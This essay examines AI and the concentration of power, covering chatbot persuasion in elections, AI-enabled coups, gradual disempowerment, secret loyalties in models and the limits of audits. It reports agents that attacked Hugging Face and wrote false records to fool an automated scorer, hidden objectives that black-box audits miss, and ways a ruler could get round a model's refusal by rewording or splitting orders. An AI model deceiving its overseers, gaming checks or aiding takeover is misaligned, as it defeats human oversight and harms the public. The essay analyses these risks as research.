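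As a rough estimate from Pew's figures, 80,000 out of a million adults would use a chatbot for election information and 32,000 would ask it for suggestions. If one in 25 of those 32,000 switched, as in the American experiment, 1,280 people would change their vote. If they all moved from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by 2,560 votes. That could decide only a very close race, and only if the chatbots all favored the same candidate. The estimate could be too low, because people who ask for advice may be easier to sway than committed supporters. None of these midterm studies measured whether chatbots changed anyone's actual vote.

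### Help for voters, and who controls it

The effects are likely to be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to take part, and the typical conversation in the contest with the debaters lasted 14 minutes. Voters at home can close the chat whenever they like. They also hear from the other side, while participants heard only one case before giving their rating. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out.

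The persuasive effects of rival campaigns' chatbots may not cancel out if both campaigns depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for, and so tilt the contest even if every campaign has equal access. People also use chatbots for reasons unrelated to politics, so the company doesn't need to persuade them to sit through a campaign message. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Wilkins quotes Rand, who worries that AI companies could "put a thumb on the scale".

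The economist Lionel Page thinks AI could instead give citizens more power over politicians. In *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), he imagines voters using AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and her earlier statements. Politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did. Automated checks can also serve the public. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items and publishes what it finds.

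Some voters already use chatbots in this way. In Pew's survey, 71% of those who consulted chatbots about the elections did so to check things they had heard elsewhere. A voter who would not otherwise have searched gains something from this even if the chatbot is no better than a search engine. But Page adds the condition that the models must serve the individual user, and he relies on competition and transparency to stop companies from shaping the answers to suit particular interests. Transparency is still lacking. Companies do not even disclose how their chatbots choose sources, as a researcher points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

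Competition between chatbots helps voters only if the chatbots do not all make the same mistake. In late October a video, probably altered with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. The video resembled Russian disinformation. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked about the accusation, Google's AI Overview, its Gemini chatbot and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. A voter who checked Gemini against Copilot would have found the same false claim in both. The tools gave better answers after journalists debunked the video, because they could then cite the journalists.

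## Taking or keeping power with AI in place of people

A politician courts voters because she can't win without them. A dictator can ignore votes, but he still needs soldiers to keep order, officials to carry out his decisions, and workers whose taxes pay for both. If AI systems could do all of those jobs, he might be able to ignore what nearly everyone wants.

### Why rulers have needed other people

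The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can seize or hold power over a country without the work of many soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
2. Those people can refuse to cooperate, and the risk that they will limits what rulers do.
3. AI systems could come to do most of that work.
4. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed him would lose little if people refused.

If all four are true, people stand to lose a check on power that has never depended on any law.

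Dean Ball of OpenAI makes most of this case in a September 2026 essay that launched the company's AI Futures blog, though he says the views are his own. He argues that political power has always depended on labour. Governments enforce their will through soldiers, police and officials, and pay them with taxes on what other people earn or make. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace the officials, and data centres could produce the revenue. People might still vote throughout. Ball borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, who doubted that such written limits would be enough to hold back tyranny.

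Wiener counted armies and bureaus as machines that used people as cogs. If Ball is right, such organizations were hard to misuse because the people in them could object.

Soldiers who refused orders have stopped some rulers but not others. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The government jailed him and sent the soldiers in under other commanders. A government can replace one general much more easily than half an army, so refusal works when enough people join in at once.

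A ruler may most need the support of the people closest to him. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a coup. Company leaders have similarly relied on boards and senior executives. An unpopular dictator can stay in power for decades if his generals are loyal, but loyal AI systems could reduce his need for the generals too.

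### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments and markets without anyone trying to take it from them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But institutions also serve people because they need people. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and this need helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

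Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on what workers earn and spend. A strike by half of them would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax and the workers' share falls to 10%, the same strike would cost the government 5%.

Something similar has happened in "rentier states", which live mainly off oil or other natural wealth. Their rulers need little from taxpayers and can use the income from these resources to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, because it has had oil wealth for half a century and is still thoroughly democratic. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes and conscripts its citizens. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive if the state needed nothing from anyone.

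The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone intending it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so decide faster. Young people see this and don't train for the job, so employers find fewer qualified applicants and have more reason to buy software. An army automates because a rival army has, and a tax office automates to save money. AI companies grow rich enough to push laws and public opinion towards more automation.

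Life might be pleasant for a long time, with less crime, better services and a growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but can no longer change much. The disempowerment becomes absolute when AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a rich economy.

They also warn that using one institution to repair another can shift the problem. For instance, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the government for money, and the government would depend on the companies.

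*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because layoffs on that scale could bring strikes, voter backlash and new restrictions while workers still had labor to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist automation will lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for companies in the same market but less so for countries, which can fall behind for a long time and still survive.

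They also report that wages and other pay for work have taken about 60% of American national income for over a century, through repeated waves of automation. They think AI is different because it could do both the old jobs and the new ones automation creates. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and the record so far is evidence against it.

### Soldiers that obey one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about deliberate attempts to take power. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties like those described above, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities.

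A president who orders the army to arrest the legislature today depends on generals, colonels and sergeants, any of whom may stall, leak the order or refuse. If engineers build the army's AI systems to obey whoever heads the chain of command, the president can bypass these people without any hidden tampering. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, calls this a flawed command structure.

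Armies want weapons that obey, so they could easily end up with AI weapons that follow unlawful orders. Engineers could build a system to refuse such orders, or to require approval from several people before acting inside the country. But a weapon that pauses to check whether an order is lawful may pause at the wrong moment in a real war, and a general might reasonably prefer one that doesn't. Opacity makes it harder to check which design the engineers chose. Anyone can read a soldier's oath, but a member of parliament who wants to know whom a fleet of drones will obey must trust the people who trained them.

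A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because they persuaded everyone else to stay out of it, so a plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army. He wouldn't need to automate every government office either. A leader who fires every official likely to object will usually paralyse his government, but he could avoid this if AI systems took over their work the next day.

Large projects have needed many workers, who ask questions about what they are doing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours argues that AI will let small groups carry out large projects without convincing a workforce that the work is at least acceptable.

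The guide concedes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It also concedes that no single government makes all of the world's important decisions, so the leader of a successful coup might still be far from controlling the future. The rarity of coups is good evidence about the present, but how far it applies to an automated army depends on why coups have been rare. If they have been rare because officers in these countries won't take part, their rarity is weak evidence about what would happen with machines that are willing to take part.

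### When one company is far ahead

Exclusive access matters because a group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and attack computers without much opposition. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and raises the concern, among others, that whoever has such a model might hack an army's autonomous systems. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. This was a sensible precaution, but it also let a private company decide who got a powerful tool.

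The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains why even a small lead could become decisive once AI does most AI research. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a made-up measure of capability that doubles at a steady rate:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

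If AI capability doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every half-month, the same lead makes the company 64 times (2^6) as capable. But the rival is still only three months behind and will catch up in that time if progress stalls, so the leader has to use its advantage quickly or find a way to keep it.

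According to Cotra, the leading company could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would then rely on it for defense against everyone else's AI. If the model was loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. In Cotra's other scenario, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

The second plan would need factories and test sites as well as clever designs, and a company that built missiles would attract attention. AI also needs physical equipment. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. They see this concentration as a danger because a few owners can decide who gets AI. It also means a government has only a few buildings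 where it would need to send the police or cut the power.

A reader of Cotra's article thought it much more likely that the government would take over the AI companies, partly or entirely, and decide what their models were trained to value, which he did not find reassuring.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model that they use internally. That would end exclusive access, but it would also have given attackers access to Mythos as soon as Anthropic's own staff had it. Ball doesn't want one company to dominate either, but he thinks power is also badly balanced if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people. Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and having outsiders check that they have. This would help against a chief executive who breaks the law, but much less against a head of government who can change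 it, or who takes power step by step through emergency decrees that courts uphold.

### One set of odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a writer who uses the name nonplus, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The post appeared on 26 November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

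More than half of that risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If each condition has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance of reaching such an outcome this way is about 6% (0.23 × 0.5 × 0.5). The estimate excludes rule by a few hundred people and gradual disempowerment in which nobody is in charge.

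nonplus admits that the ranges are wide and that the numbers come from gut estimates, combined with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. There is no record of similar events to test them against, so 23% shouldn't carry much more weight than "quite possible". The comparison between routes is more useful because it rests on a reason that readers can check. Governments have armies and companies don't, and a company that wants to take over a country usually has to deal with both its own government and its competitors.

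### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police in China already use AI to deal with public unrest. In "AI-tocracy" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues compared records of local unrest with government purchases and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest.

Areas that bought facial recognition might have calmed down for other reasons, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People protest less in bad weather. In places that had bought more of the technology, good weather increased protest by less. This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition suppressed protest, though protest records can miss unrest that nobody reported.

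The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more new software, including products for ordinary customers. Repression and technological progress seem to have helped each other in this industry, though people sometimes hope that repression will hold back a country's technology. This makes it easier to imagine an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. In later work on exports, the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest.

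Police officers still made the arrests. Facial recognition helped loyal officers find people, but a government whose officers refused to act would have gained little from it. Protest also remained possible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to allow any lawful use of its AI, Claude. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department said it had no interest in those two uses, but that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions.

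Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In the past, an agency would have needed an enormous staff to do this for a whole population.

In late February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

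Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It showed how hard a government can press a company that refuses its demands, and how soon another supplier may be available. It is less clear who should have won, because the department answers to an elected president and to Congress, while nobody elected Anthropic. A company with the power to stop a government from spying on its citizens might also be able to stop it from defending them.

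In a television interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the interview in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* and objects that companies still decide for themselves whether and how to use public advice. It gives the example of about 1,000 Americans whom Anthropic and a nonprofit brought together to help revise the principles for Claude.

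### Whether a model can refuse as a soldier can

In the Pentagon dispute, executives refused, but Anthropic also wants Claude itself to refuse. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a statement of how the company wants the model to behave, which it uses in training. The document compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed "many hands" to help them, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the methods are fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still check the result, and whether anyone is hiding what is being done.

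A model that did this reliably would be a better safeguard than most soldiers. It wouldn't fear prison or need its salary. But soldiers make up their minds separately, at least to some extent, and copies of a model may not. Suppose a ruler needs 900 of 1,000 soldiers to obey an order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. About 800 will obey, and the plan will almost certainly fail. Now suppose he has 1,000 copies of one model, and there is an 80% chance that the model treats the order as legitimate. If all the copies react in the same way, he has an 80% chance of getting all 1,000. (Real soldiers watch each other, so they aren't independent either, but nobody can copy one soldier's decision a thousand times.)

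If the model refuses, the ruler can also try again. He can reword the order, leave out details such as the crowd in the square, or divide the job into pieces that look harmless. For example, one copy of the model might plan a fuel delivery while another lists addresses. A soldier will remember having refused, but someone who controls a model can start a new conversation with no record of the refusal, or train the model to comply.

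In its constitution, Anthropic does not ask Claude to prevent that last step. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it may not deceive or sabotage its legitimate overseers, or resist when they retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model that resists correction whenever it judges the correction to be wrong could escape its operator's control. But the model's refusal then depends on the people who can change its weights. The constitution also covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

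The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such refusals can be fragile, since only a few agents held out against the others. The agents were OpenAI's models in an unusual test, and Claude might do better, but a plotter could surely produce something more convincing than the "GO" that one agent took as authorisation.

### Rivals, courts and time

It may be a long time before AI can do the work. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. The 69-year gap shows that neither date is very reliable. Armies will probably also be cautious about autonomous weapons, unless a war or an arms race hurries them. Slow adoption would give legislatures time to decide whom such systems should obey, but a plotter who needs only a few automated battalions may not have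 to wait until AI can do everything.

Competition between companies would help if it kept any of them from getting far ahead, because consumers and rival politicians would then have AI nearly as good as the leader's. But Cotra points out that a tight race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe, and that nobody knows how to keep several companies level. Competition is also a poor defence against a government, which can choose the supplier that objects least or order all of them to comply.

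Other governments are a better defence against that. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and a president who took over one country with AI would still face others with armies, nuclear weapons and AI of their own. Those countries should limit his power abroad, but they may not protect the people he governs.

Courts can act earlier, as the California judge did when she blocked the measures against Anthropic. But courts have no soldiers, so they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Officials usually comply partly because they expect their colleagues to. If an AI system that takes instructions from the president has replaced those officials, whether a ruling is carried out depends on how the system was trained.

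80,000 Hours is somewhat hopeful because nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now. Generals gain nothing from an army that no longer needs them, and the head of one AI company has good reason to stop another from winning outright. Such leaders will have the most influence before the new systems replace anyone. If a ministry needs a general's approval for a fleet of drones, for example, he can refuse to sign until he is told whose orders the drones will follow and someone else has checked the answer.

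## Whether loss of control and abuse of power exclude or worsen each other

A general who asks whose orders a fleet of drones will follow assumes that it will follow somebody's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on nobody's orders. A dictator could do little with weapons like that, but perfectly obedient ones would suit him well. It may therefore seem that the more people have to fear from loss of control, the less they have to fear from abuse of power, and vice versa.

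*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people do. If such a system is misaligned, it may seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. If researchers solve alignment, so that the system reliably does what the people controlling it intend, those people would hold more power than anyone ever has, and plausibly no person deserves that much trust.

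### Control by whom

Distinguishing an operator's ability to control its system from outsiders' ability to inspect it removes part of the contradiction. Some systems allow both, some allow only one or the other, and some allow neither.

| | Outsiders can inspect it | Outsiders cannot inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator can control it** | Allegheny County's screening tool: staff can overrule the score, and researchers have studied the method | Project Nessie: Amazon allegedly turned it on and off at least eight times without shoppers knowing it existed |
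| **Operator cannot reliably control it** | DeepSeek's R1: planted text got users past its safeguards, but anyone can download and study the weights | OpenAI's agents in July 2026: the company noticed too late, and Hugging Face saw only an unknown intruder |

A tyrant would like a system that he controls and nobody else can inspect. The public is also at a disadvantage when nobody can inspect a system its operator can't control, because outsiders can't warn the operator about a fault they can't see. Better control would help OpenAI prevent another incident like the one in July, but it would not by itself let anyone outside the company check what the agents were for.

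An operator also does not need much control over a system to abuse it, because AI that is too unreliable to run a power station can still produce pretexts. Justin Fox could not say how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI", and some of its answers made no sense, but he wanted grants to cancel and it supplied them. A secret police force could similarly frighten a city with software that picked the wrong suspect half the time.

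### A calculation with three guesses

The trade-off still exists where the stakes are highest, and a rough calculation shows how it might work. Let a be the chance that researchers solve alignment. If they do, take nonplus's 23% as the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. If they don't, assume a 50% chance that AI systems take over.

risk of extreme power concentration = 0.23 × a

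risk of AI takeover = 0.5 × (1 − a)

| Chance that researchers solve alignment | Extreme power concentration | AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5% | 25% | 36.5% |
| 90% | 20.7% | 5% | 25.7% |

Progress on alignment nearly doubles the risk of rule by a few people, but the total risk falls by more than ten percentage points. It falls only because 50% is larger than 23%, and both figures are guesses, as is any value of a. The 50% resembles Christiano's "coin flip", but he was giving the overall chance of a takeover if developers rushed, not the chance if alignment failed. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence arrives.

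Adding the two risks treats the outcomes as equally bad, which people dispute. Suppose that rule by a few people is w times as bad as an AI takeover. Raising a then reduces the expected harm only if 0.23 × w is less than 0.5, so w must be below about 2.2. Someone who thought such rule was three times as bad would conclude from the same figures that solving alignment increases the expected harm.

Some bad outcomes appear in neither column. David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI serves particular people or groups faithfully, civilisation could drift towards something no one wants, such as growth for its own sake. Some outcomes that the calculation does count might not be disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not proof of catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the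 influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail.

The calculation assumes that alignment either works or doesn't, which may be its most serious simplification. A system might obey its owner in nearly everything, help him take over a country, and then stop obeying him. That would be both an abuse of power and a loss of control. The calculation also holds the 23% and the 50% fixed while a changes, although the same decisions by companies and governments could affect all three.

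### How each danger feeds the other

Racing is one such decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. On average they gave 18.0% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. The margins of error overlap so much that the order means little, and the category for power included unequal sharing of AI's benefits as well as anything like a coup. The figures don't show how far the two risks depend on each other, but companies that expect the winner to take everything have more reason to skip safety work, and the winner may be a company that skipped it.

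80,000 Hours considers the opposing argument that concentrated power might make an AI takeover less likely, because a sole developer would have no rivals pushing it to cut corners. This may be true of a company that is already the sole developer, but 80,000 Hours also says that competing to reach that position could raise the stakes and make every competitor more willing to take risks.

Secrecy does similar damage. An executive who is building a system to serve himself has to keep out the people who might expose him, and they are largely the same people who might notice that the system has learned something he never intended. Even an honest company that hides its methods from competitors loses some of this scrutiny.

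A plotter who feared that his AI might turn on him could be less willing to stake a coup on it. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason why power might stay distributed. Progress on alignment would remove that deterrent. The deterrent works only on people who see the danger, though, and an ambitious leader may be badly placed to see it. He would judge his system by its reports and its behavior so far. Some of the agents in July wrote false records to fool an automated scorer, and a ruler who had replaced his officials with software would depend on records of that kind. He would also have few people to ask, having removed anyone likely to object to his plans.

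A leader who uses AI to take power might not need it to stay reliable for long. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggests that a plotter could succeed with about 10% of the AI systems secretly loyal to him, if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. A leader could therefore have enough control over AI to take power but too little to stop the AI from later taking it from him.

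Davidson also compares the two dangers in a passage quoted in *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*. In one scenario, people develop a misaligned superhuman AI that seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them. The scenarios differ in where the AI's aim came from, and an investigator who can see only the system's behaviour may be unable to tell which one occurred.

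Milder examples already exist. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, reports that other researchers found eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. Some of those models came from American developers, so deliberate tampering by a Chinese official is unlikely to explain the shift in all of them. The text they were trained on is a more likely cause, but the models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

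Because the causes overlap, some precautions work against both dangers. Searching an AI system for hidden aims, for example, may find one whether a person planted it or training produced it by accident. Other precautions protect against one would-be ruler but strengthen another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company executive to seize power but easier for a government official.

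### Blaming the machine

An operator that has abused its power can also claim to have lost control. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue more broadly that describing deep learning as a kind of magic protects its makers from accountability. They say experts, journalists and critics alike describe it as beyond anyone's understanding and yet able to see into people's identities and characters. A company can then take credit for the system's accuracy and, when the system does harm, claim that no one could have known.

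Their evidence is mostly the language people use to describe deep learning. Stuart Russell called it "a kind of magic" because nobody could fully explain why it worked, and a reporter for *Wired* saw genius in one of AlphaGo's moves. Their best example is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski could not easily explain the difference, but they suggested that faces contain more information about sexuality than the human brain can perceive.

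Campolo and Crawford reply that outperforming one group of paid online workers shows very little about human abilities in general, and even less about whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face. All the photographs were of white people, and the study recognised only two sexual orientations. They are right that an impressive accuracy figure can distract readers from such human choices.

Campolo and Crawford show no case in which the makers of an opaque system escaped responsibility for it. The American government blamed ChatGPT for discrimination, and the judge rejected that excuse. The Dutch tax authority was fined although its model was a black box. After the July attack, OpenAI published a chronology that included its own staff's decision to let the test continue, instead of blaming the system's opacity.

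These cases are weaker evidence against them than they look, because they are the ones where somebody got hold of the records. Where the excuse works, there may be no ruling. The American and Dutch cases also concerned public bodies that used a system, and a company that built one could more plausibly say it hadn't foreseen what its network would learn. xAI said something close to this when Grok turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's opinions. But xAI was protected because only it had the records, and describing Grok in plainer language would not have changed that.

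### Rule by a few people or by AI

Whether solving alignment is worth the added risk of tyranny depends partly on whether a takeover by AI or by humans would be worse. Most work on AI safety has treated an AI takeover as the outcome to avoid. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward the view that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls his article a rough research note.

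Davidson claims that present models are kinder, more honest and more patient than most people. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers can watch a model constantly during training and try to reward only good conduct. But most people would never seize power, so the relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would. Davidson thinks that the people would tend to be self-obsessed, and that some would be sadistic or vengeful. An AI takeover would also be a bad sign, because it would mean that training had failed. But training might have failed mainly to make the AI accept correction, while still giving it aims that people would recognise as broadly good. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler.

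Davidson himself raises some of the best objections. Developers train current models heavily to be helpful and honest, but later models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done. An AI trained that way might fill the future with activity of little value to anyone. This worry has become more concrete since he published the note in January 2025, because the July agents' training had sometimes rewarded cheating. He also grants that a dictator with nothing left to fear would have less reason to mistreat people.

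In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader disputed that an AI's aims would be recognisable. Networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers wanted, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot. The reader added that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction without aiming for it. A terrible regime may still end as long as people survive.

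Another reader answered that past tyrants spared some of their subjects partly because they needed them, so history is little guide to how a tyrant would behave if AI could replace everyone. The first reader thought a tyrant would still want people around, because most of what people want, from love to frightened obedience, has to come from other people. This is a reason to expect that some people would survive, but not that they would be treated well.

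There is also less reason than there used to be to hope that a regime will end. 80,000 Hours points out that human dictators die, but that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently. Even so, the strongest reason to think an AI takeover would be worse than a dictatorship seems to be that a dictatorship might still end, while extinction is permanent, at least if the takeover is likely to kill everyone.

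Davidson does not say how much worse he thinks human rule would be. If he means slightly worse, w stays below 2.2, and solving alignment still reduces the expected harm in the calculation above. Two points from the LessWrong discussion could justify a higher w. First, further alignment work changes the outcome only where alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed, and an AI that narrowly failed would be more likely to keep some human values. Second, a cruel ruler with obedient AI could keep people alive to make them suffer, which one reader considered potentially worse than extinction.

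## Audits, disclosure and law as checks on opaque systems

People who disagree about whether a runaway system or a tyrant would be worse can still agree that outsiders need a way to spot both. Audits could help, but their value depends largely on what the auditor can see. An auditor who sees only a model's answers may, in good faith, pass a model with a secret loyalty.

### What each kind of access can reveal

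*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access sees only the system's outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor study and alter the weights, while various forms of "grey-box" access show only part of the internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how the developer built and used the system, such as training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests.

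An auditor who can see only the outputs of the mortgage chatbot, which an engineer secretly trained to favour one builder's flats, can still check it for discrimination by submitting the same customer under two surnames. This tests the system as it actually behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this black-box access is therefore the minimum an auditor needs, and adds that it carries fewer risks than deeper access.

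Passing such tests is weak evidence that a system is sound. If the auditor tries random conversations and finds no steering in any of them, she can estimate how much she might have missed, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate of steering ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean conversations

Even if an auditor finds nothing wrong in 3,000 test conversations, the chatbot might still be steering one customer in 1,000. That estimate assumes the tests resemble real use, and a secret loyalty may depend on a condition the auditor never thought to try. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't tell whether the model behaves well or a separate filter is blocking its bad answers. Lamerton and Roger's later experiments support these doubts, since their black-box techniques found nothing until the auditor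 knew which politician the model favoured.

With the weights, the auditor can search much more efficiently. She can use the same gradients that developers use in training to work out how to change a question so that a forbidden answer becomes more likely. She can also train a copy of the model on a few harmful examples to see whether it regains a dangerous ability that safety training had only suppressed.

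Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may be telling users what they want to hear about politics. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs has to collect examples and judge them. If she can also see its internal activity, she can check whether anything in it distinguishes users who say they are conservative from users who say they are liberal. If nothing does, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to their politics, but finding such a signal would prove little. The same check might help rule out a loyalty that activates only when the model talks to one politician's supporters.

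An auditor might learn from the weights that the chatbot favours the builder, but not who arranged it. The developer's records might show who did. They could include thousands of training conversations that praised his flats and the name of the engineer who added them, or an internal test that detected the steering and a manager's decision to ignore it. In the 2025 auditing game, only the team without access to the training data failed to find the hidden objective.

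The July attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for treating access to staff and to a company's internal use of its models as a separate level of access, which Casper and colleagues don't do. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model that caused most of the trouble. METR's investigators, however, worked inside the company. Similar access could reveal that a chief executive is keeping a stronger model for his own use. Even if he gives an order without writing it down, the engineers who heard it can tell an auditor.

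At the time Casper and colleagues were writing, outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly been given black-box access and some summary documents. They argue that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires more. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which the company said there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

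### The rules in December 2026

American states, the European Union and AI companies have all adopted rules or made promises about inspecting AI systems, but these differ greatly in who inspects and what happens afterward.

| Rule or promise | Who inspects | Who gets the findings | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The Commission | Fines or restricted access to the EU market |
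| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the company hires | The company, with redacted copies for the state and the public | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | No required outside auditor | The state, through the company's own reports | Fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor, if the company wants one | The company | None for declining an audit |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | No public body has a legal right to them | None |
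| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | No public body has a legal right to them | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

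The European Commission starts by asking for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It sent its first requests in late August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

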